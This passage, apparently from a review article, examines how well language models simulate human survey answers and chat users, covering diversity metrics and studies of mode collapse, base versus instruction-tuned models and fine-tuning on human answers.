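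Correlations between answers to different questions provide another test. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, simulated ten demographic groups answering 193 questions from the World Values Survey. Models fine-tuned on each group's Reddit posts matched the answers to single questions better than a model with persona prompts. Persona prompting came slightly closer to the human correlations, but neither method matched them. Each correlation used only ten group averages, so the results describe differences between groups, not how opinions combine in one person.

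In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), adding randomness by raising the temperature above each model's default moved these correlations between questionnaires further from the human ones in all three models.

A researcher can join each respondent's free-text answers into one text before embedding it. MAUVE and Fréchet distance scores can then worsen if a simulator combines opinions that people rarely hold together. The scores still won't show whether each simulated respondent's opinions match those of the person being simulated.

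### Problems with the human answers

Both metrics measure how closely simulated responses match the human sample, whether or not that sample represents the right population. One of Doudkin's comparisons had a simulated sample of all UK adults but human figures only for internet users, so the study left it out of the main results. Some surveys supply weights to correct for over- or under-represented groups. A researcher can use these weights to compute MAUVE's cluster shares and the means and covariances in the Fréchet distance, but they can't make up for a group that is missing from the sample.

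Some "human" answers may also come from chatbots, since people who take online surveys sometimes use them for open-ended questions. This makes a simulator look better than it is. For the model that gives one of four kinds of answer 85% of the time, the JS divergence between its answers and the human ones is 0.196. If a third of the "human" answers come from the same model, the divergence falls to 0.092.

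A baseline from split halves of the human data won't reveal chatbot-written answers, because both halves contain about the same share of them. Researchers have to prevent or detect these answers during data collection, for example by blocking pasted text or recording how people type. Answers collected before chatbots became common avoid the problem, but opinions may have changed since then, and the answers may be in the model's training data.

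### Facts and the effects of a treatment

Neither metric measures whether answers are true. A faithful simulator should get a factual question wrong about as often as people do. Kang and colleagues point out that both base and instruction-tuned models have trouble leaving out knowledge that the simulated person wouldn't have. A researcher can measure this by asking the model factual questions and comparing its error rates with human ones.

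Comparing pooled answers from an experiment can't show whether a simulator reproduces the treatment's effect. Suppose 40% of people support a policy after reading a neutral text and 60% after reading an argument for it. If the groups are the same size, 50% support it overall. A simulator that produces 50% support in both groups matches the pooled answers but shows no effect of the argument. A simulator that produces 60% support after the neutral text and 40% after the argument also matches them, but it reverses the effect. The researcher therefore has to compare the effect in people with the effect in the simulator.

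A simulation can also get the average effect right while losing the variation between people, as the title of *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* suggests. If every simulated person in the neutral group rated the policy 4 and everyone in the other group rated it 5, the average effect would be 1 point. That might match the human result exactly, even though the simulated people within each group all gave the same answer.

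## What the measurements have found in simulated human text

Most studies find that text simulated by instruction-tuned models varies less than human text, but the size of the gap depends on what the researchers compare. Simulated chat messages can be close to human ones individually while whole simulated conversations are still far from human conversations. On certain tasks, some models produce more varied text than people do.

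### Base and instruction-tuned models as chat users

Kang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, so differences in size or pretraining can't explain the results. Each model wrote the next user message in real conversations from Reddit, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot logs. The table gives MAUVE scores comparing the models' messages with the ones people actually wrote, using 1,024 conversations from each collection. The base model's score comes first in each pair.

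| Model | Reddit | WildChat | LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.95 / 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 / 0.41 | 0.96 / 0.46 | 0.95 / 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.96 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.83 |

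The base model scored higher in all 18 comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.54. There is no human baseline, but we can estimate one. MAUVE's automatic setting uses about one cluster for every ten texts in a set, and with that setting the earlier approximation gives a score of about 0.97 for two human samples. If Kang and colleagues used it, most of the base models came about as close to the real messages as a second human sample would. The exception is Llama's base model, which scored clearly lower on both sets of chatbot logs.

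Some of the base models' advantage may come from memorization. All three collections were public before developers trained the newer models, so the training data may have included some of the conversations. The instruction-tuned models might also have done better on the chatbot logs with a more detailed prompt, since they were only told to continue naturally as the user.

The base models did much worse on two collections in which people had assigned goals. In MultiWOZ, people look for restaurants and attractions in Cambridge, and in DialOp they plan a trip with another person who plays the assistant. Base models scored between 0.46 and 0.71 on these, and instruction-tuned models between 0.08 and 0.75. On MultiWOZ, both instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models scored slightly higher than their base versions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models sometimes produce replies that don't belong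 in the conversation and stray from what the person wanted. These faults probably lower scores more in such narrow tasks than in open-ended chat.

In the DialOp results, instruction-tuned models also expressed more of the assigned preferences in each message than people did. Another language model counted an average of 0.9 per message for people, 0.9 to 1.2 for base models, and 2.8 to 6.6 for instruction-tuned models. Part of this difference comes from the counting, because instruction-tuned models tend to repeat the assigned wording, which is easier to recognise than a paraphrase.

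### A high MAUVE score with little variety

Kang and colleagues also used the Vendi score to measure the variety among a model's eight replies to the same conversation, which MAUVE does not measure. On WildChat, all six base models scored between 5.9 and 6.2 out of a maximum of 8. The instruction-tuned models' replies varied less, and the ones with the least varied replies had the best MAUVE scores.

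| Instruction-tuned model | Vendi score, WildChat | MAUVE, WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.4 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.3 | 0.87 |

The same two Qwen3 models also had the highest MAUVE scores and the lowest Vendi scores on LMSYS, which shows the problem with pooled comparisons in real data. Qwen3 14B's replies to different conversations are spread over the clusters roughly as human replies are, but its replies to any one conversation are much alike. A developer who simulates one user per conversation might accept that, but a survey researcher who sends the same question hundreds of times could not. The researcher would choose the wrong model by relying on MAUVE.

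These Vendi scores probably understate the loss of variety, because Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before computing them. If a model gives one reply six times and two completely different replies once each, the Vendi score of all eight replies is 2.1, but it rises to 3 after the duplicates are removed. This step raises scores most for models that often repeat themselves word for word.

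### One model writes and another chooses

Base models write more varied messages, but instruction-tuned models are better at judging whether a reply fits the conversation. Kang and colleagues combine the two in a "tandem model". The base model writes several candidate messages, and the instruction-tuned model picks one. It must copy that message word for word, so it can't rewrite it in its own style.

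In the next table, Qwen3 14B chooses among messages written by Mistral's base model, except in the last column, which is a control where Qwen3 14B also writes the messages. Each cell gives MAUVE, then the Vendi score.

| Collection | Mistral base alone | Mistral base writes, Qwen3 chooses | Qwen3 writes and chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97, 6.2 | 0.93, 5.4 | 0.73, 3.1 |
| WildChat | 0.97, 6.0 | 0.97, 5.1 | not reported |
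| LMSYS | 0.95, 6.2 | 0.94, 5.3 | 0.81, 2.8 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67, 5.1 | 0.87, 3.9 | 0.10, 2.1 |
| DialOp | 0.59, 6.4 | 0.57, 5.8 | not reported |

The control shows that variety depends mainly on which model writes the candidates. When Qwen3 did the choosing, candidates from the base model gave far better results than Qwen3's own. Choosing still lowered the Vendi score by 10 to 22% in every collection. The base model alone did better on diversity throughout, although Kang and colleagues write that tandem models achieve the best overall accuracy and diversity.

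The clearest gain in MAUVE was on MultiWOZ, where the base model had done poorly, but the gain depended on which model wrote the candidates. When Qwen3's own base model wrote them, choosing among them lowered the MultiWOZ score from 0.71 to 0.40. Because the results vary this much, a researcher would have to test each pair of models on the task at hand.

The tandem model with Mistral also came closest to people in what its MultiWOZ messages do, such as informing, requesting or thanking. Kang and colleagues compared sequences of three such acts using the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the JS divergence. The distance was 0.28 for the tandem model, 0.33 for Mistral's base model, 0.35 for its instruction-tuned version and 0.39 for Qwen3 14B. However, both instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models came slightly closer to people than their base versions did. Labelling errors also add to these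 distances. A program labelled the models' messages, and it matched the existing labels on the human messages only 88.6% of the time.

### Newer models and whole conversations

The models in that study have at most 24 billion parameters. Mehri and colleagues tested larger and newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had them play the user for an entire conversation. They gave each simulator the goals of real WildChat users and compared descriptions of how the real and simulated users behaved. This table gives the JS divergence from real users for some of the 24 simulators.

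| Simulated by | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| humanlm-opinion, trained to simulate people | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real users' messages | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.025 with samples of this size, so the baseline is about as low as it could be, and the other real users are indistinguishable from the first group at this level of detail. Even the best simulator's divergence on coding is about nine times the baseline. The highest possible divergence is 0.69, so Qwen3.5 2B behaved almost entirely unlike real users on writing tasks.

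Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result on writing apart from UserLM-8b, whose training data overlapped with the test conversations. On coding, humanlm-opinion matched the best commercial models with only 8 billion parameters. Larger models did consistently better in the Gemma and gpt-oss families, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model came closer to real users than the 70-billion-parameter one on both tasks.

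Lost coverage accounts for only part of the gap. The near-equal KL divergences mentioned earlier also point to precision failure, although smoothing may have made them look more alike than they were. The clusters show both failures too. Users were more often terse, businesslike and commanding in the coding clusters where real users outnumbered Gemini's simulated ones. Users were friendlier in the coding clusters where simulated users dominated, and they thanked the assistant enthusiastically and added greetings and farewells. Gemini did reproduce some less agreeable behaviour, such as rejecting a proposed solution or pointing out an error.

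The simulators also resembled one another. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the JS divergence was below 0.10, much smaller than any simulator's divergence from real users. To get more variety, Mehri and colleagues tried drawing each conversation at random from one of two simulators. Some improvement is guaranteed by the mathematics. For an even mixture of simulators with distributions Q₁ and Q₂,

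JS(P, ½Q₁ + ½Q₂) ≤ ½ · JS(P, Q₁) + ½ · JS(P, Q₂)

Apart from sampling error, a mixture therefore never scores worse than the average of its parts. It can also beat the better of the two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together scored 0.226 on coding, against 0.246 for Gemini alone, which closes about a tenth of the gap to the human baseline. Gemma 4 31B mixed with Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.346, worse than Gemma's own 0.297, because the two behave similarly and Haiku is further from real users.

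### Differences between simulated people

Variation in a set of answers doesn't have to come from differences between people. Someone who picks blue for "obligation" today might pick grey tomorrow. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used an experiment that separates the two. People had chosen a colour for each of 199 words, and later chose again. If everyone held the same vague association, one person's two choices would differ as much as the choices of two different people. The researchers therefore measured, for each word,

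|average difference within a person − average difference between people| / √2

and averaged the result over the words. It is 0 when simulated people differ only by chance. For the human participants it was 15.82, in units of perceived colour difference.

None of the models that Murthy and colleagues could score came near this value. They tested pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters, most pairs being one model before and after preference training, and simulated 150 people with each model. Preference training lowered the measure by about 0.5, or 3% of the human value, so it can explain only a small part of the shortfall. Most of the "before" models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and the only base model gave too many invalid answers to score, so the experiment can't show how much diversity was lost during supervised fine-tuning.

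In a second task, people judged which of two things was more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The language models mostly scored far lower, with a few exceptions among those without preference training. They generally didn't disagree more about politicians than about animals.

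The simulated people in this task agreed with one another no more often than real people did, and sometimes less. Their answers varied, but they didn't form groups with different concepts. A score that measures only how much answers vary would miss this. Prompts can also add variation that doesn't come from simulating different people. In the colour task, unrelated or scrambled sentences from Wikipedia raised the models' diversity more than demographic personas did. These models are now old and small, so the values may not apply to current ones, but the test would work on any model.

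### One person at a time or a whole population

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, tested simulated participants on first-click tests, which are used in commercial design research. In these tests, people see a picture of a web page or an app and show where they would click to complete a task. The researchers obtained 12 tests from different organisations, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks in total, and repeated them with GPT-4.1. In the main condition, a single prompt described the whole group of participants and the model returned the number of clicks on each part of the page. In another, the model simulated each participant separately.

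| | People | Whole group in one prompt | One participant per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different places clicked per task | 9.0 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Evenness of clicks (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Average distance between written answers | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Words per written answer | 13 | 9 | 34 |

When the model simulated participants one at a time, almost all of them clicked in the same place despite their different personas. The distribution of clicks differed significantly from the human one in 96% of tasks, compared with 53% when the model simulated the whole group. The written answers also lost diversity. If answers fell into equally frequent kinds that were completely unlike each other, the three average distances in the table would correspond to about 4.2, 3.3 and 1.4 kinds.

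This agrees with Doudkin's finding that models estimated a population's answers better when they did so directly than when they simulated its members. It also fits the earlier results on asking for several answers at once, because a model writing a list has its previous answers in context and can avoid repeating them.

But the extra variety from the group prompt often didn't match the variety among people. In most tasks, GPT-4.1 gave one place the overwhelming majority of clicks, and this was the most popular place among people in only 71% of tasks. Some of its remaining clicks went to places that people ignored, while some places that were popular with people got few or none. Its suggestions for improving a page also varied, but many matched none of the human suggestions. Kuric and colleagues call this "fake variability".

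The fault was different for questions with fixed options, mostly rating scales. The group prompt's answers were spread about as evenly as people's (0.76 against 0.72), but the model's ratings had nearly the same distribution for every question, with a peak at the highest or second-highest rating. On seven-point scales, the share of top ratings varied between questions with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for people and 9 for the model. Kang's Qwen3 users had the opposite fault, with enough variety between conversations but too little within each one.

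People tended to skip optional questions when they had nothing to add, but the simulated participants always answered. When asked at the end whether they wanted to share anything else, many people commented on the test itself, while GPT-4.1 answered only "yes" or "no".

Kuric and colleagues also tried GPT-5.2, which can reason before it answers. Its clicks were somewhat more evenly spread (0.54), though still less evenly than people's, and its written answers were less varied than GPT-4.1's. Replacing the detailed description of the participants with a generic one did not significantly change the clicks. The researchers conclude that sampling settings don't help much either, but they only lowered the temperature, from 1 to 0.2, and didn't test a higher one.

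The three researchers ran each condition only once, after a pretest in which three runs gave very similar results. Two of them work at the Slovak University of Technology, and all three are affiliated with the research arm of UXtweak, a company whose platform runs tests with human participants. The company would therefore benefit if synthetic participants failed, but the loss of variety with separate prompts is too large to depend on the researchers' interpretation.

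### Open-ended survey answers

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, compared model-written answers with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The model's answers were more alike and more positive, especially when sensitive questions asked for descriptions of social groups. The answers missing there are likely to include the hostile or uncomfortable ones that a researcher may be trying to measure. In an article from Stanford's business school, Xu also mentions a milder loss, saying that human answers usually contain "some amount of snark".

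The same study surveyed about 800 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The researchers promised participants that admitting this wouldn't affect their eligibility for future studies, but some may still have denied it. The 34% includes anyone who had ever used a model this way, so the share of answers written with a model's help is probably lower. Even so, it shows a real risk that human samples contain chatbot-written answers, the problem described earlier.

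### When models vary too much

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* provides the main evidence that a lack of variety isn't inevitable. It measures how often two independent answers to the same question are identical. If the possible answers have probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, this collision probability is

C(π) = Σ πᵢ²

and 1/C is an effective number of answers. Dividing the model's collision probability by the human one gives a ratio R. A model with R = 2 has half as many effective answers as people do, while one with R below 1 is too varied.

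The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions from three large surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group. The researchers read the model's probability for each option directly, which avoids sampling error on the model's side, and compared the result with how often two real members of that group gave the same answer. The table shows the median ratio before any further training.

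| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Three of the models had clearly collapsed. Qwen3.5 2B had almost exactly as much variety as the human responses, but it wasn't a good simulator because it put too much probability on the wrong options. The median share of probability on the wrong options was at least 32% for every model and survey.

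None of the four varied clearly too much on the surveys. The cases of excess variety came from programming problems, where the researchers compared the structure of 32 programs per problem with that of human submissions. The ratio was 0.74 for one Qwen model and 0.84 for the other, but only 43% and 14% of their outputs were valid Python, and the comparison left out the rest. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid code. Some of the excess variety may therefore be different ways of getting the problem wrong, as with the base models' arithmetic mistakes described earlier.

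Kang and colleagues' results give another hint of excess variety, this time in base models. A model that matched people perfectly would have the same perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to the model, on human messages as on its own. On Reddit, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B had a perplexity of 32.2 on human messages and only 2.8 on its own, a clear sign of collapse. The base version had a perplexity of 12.9 on human messages and 16.5 on its own, so its own messages were less predictable. On WildChat, Mistral's base model had a perplexity of 3.6 on human messages and 9.0 on its own.

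A model's average surprisal on human text (the log of its perplexity) can't be lower than the text's entropy, which is its unpredictability even to a perfect model. So if the base model's surprisal is higher on its own messages than on people's, its messages are probably more random. Message length complicates this comparison because perplexity averages over tokens, and the long documents people paste into chatbots contain many predictable tokens that lower the human average.

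### Training on human answers

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also explains how a model trained on a limited number of human answers can err in either direction. Suppose many models learn from separate samples of the same size. Let p be the human distribution and b the difference between the models' average distribution and p. The expected difference in collision probability between the models and people is then

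variance between models + Σ bᵢ² + 2 · Σ pᵢ · bᵢ

The first two terms are never negative, so they can only push towards collapse. The last can have either sign. For example, if people split 70 to 30 on a question, C = 0.58. If the variance is ignored, a model that answers 90 to 10 has C = 0.82, with the squared term adding 0.08 and the last term adding 0.16. A model that answers 50 to 50 is too varied, with C = 0.50, because the squared term again adds 0.08 but the last term is −0.16.

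All three terms shrink as the model approaches the human distribution. The paper proves that the difference in collision probability can't exceed the square root of KL(P ‖ Q). With a KL divergence of 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. This bound is useful for multiple-choice answers but hardly for free text, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. An average of 0.02 per token over a 50-token answer gives a total of 1, and the bound then allows any difference.

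Training on human answers brought all four models close to the human level on all three surveys. About 3,000 examples, each one person's answer to one question, were enough to bring every median ratio within 10% of 1. On the General Social Survey, which has 376 questions, that is about eight answers per question. Very small training sets could do harm. Qwen3.5 2B's ratio on the General Social Survey rose from near 1 to 2.22 before it recovered. With all the data, up to 4.7 million examples, the median share of probability on the wrong options fell to 6–11%.

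Training also corrected a ratio that was too high. On the programming problems, it lowered Gemma 3 4B's ratio from 1.64 to 0.97 and raised the two Qwen models' ratios from 0.74 and 0.84 to 0.92 and 1.00.

The models also did well on respondents whose answers were held out of training, with median ratios of 1.03 to 1.08. But the models had trained on the same questions, and researchers have less need to simulate answers they already have. A 2026 study by Yu Xie and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that answers from 15 language models varied less than people's across seven surveys. Training one model on 1,000 records made its answers more realistic on surveys it hadn't trained on.

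### Where the studies agree and why their numbers differ

The studies agree most on the direction of the effect. In all five collections that Kang and colleagues used, every instruction-tuned model gave less varied replies to the same conversation than its base version did. In a preliminary test on writing tasks, Mehri and colleagues likewise found that the base version of Qwen3.5 4B behaved more like real users than the instruction-tuned version. Simulated survey answers, web page feedback and chat messages were also all too positive or too friendly, so this fault is unlikely to come from any one task or metric.

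The gap sizes are much harder to compare, even on the same data. Kang's instruction-tuned models reached MAUVE scores of 0.46 to 0.87 on WildChat, while none of Mehri's simulators scored above 0.23 on the dataset's coding conversations, although several were far more capable. Kang's models added one message to a real conversation, which already contained the person's earlier messages and style. Mehri's simulators were given only a goal and had to write every user message, so their habits could build up from turn to turn. Mehri and colleagues also embedded descriptions of behaviour instead of the messages, which, as described earlier, lowered the coding scores sharply.

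Another apparent conflict comes from how researchers ask for answers. Kuric and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to describe a whole population's ratings in one reply, and found a normal amount of spread. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measured the probabilities behind a single answer to survey questions, and found that three of its four models had collapsed. The two results are compatible because models often describe variety better than they produce it.

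Jensen–Shannon distance and divergence are also on different scales, because the distance is the square root of the divergence. Kuric and colleagues report an average distance of 0.48 for clicks. A distance of 0.48 corresponds to a divergence of only 0.23, compared with Gemini's divergence of 0.47 on writing.

None of these comparisons of simulated and human answers includes a Fréchet distance. The Fréchet results for text described earlier come from other uses, such as rating chatbots, comparing captions and checking artificial documents. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between simulated and real users would appear in the distance's mean term and how much in its spread term. Kang and colleagues could calculate both terms from the embeddings they already have, but with only 1,024 messages per collection, they would first need to reduce the number of dimensions.
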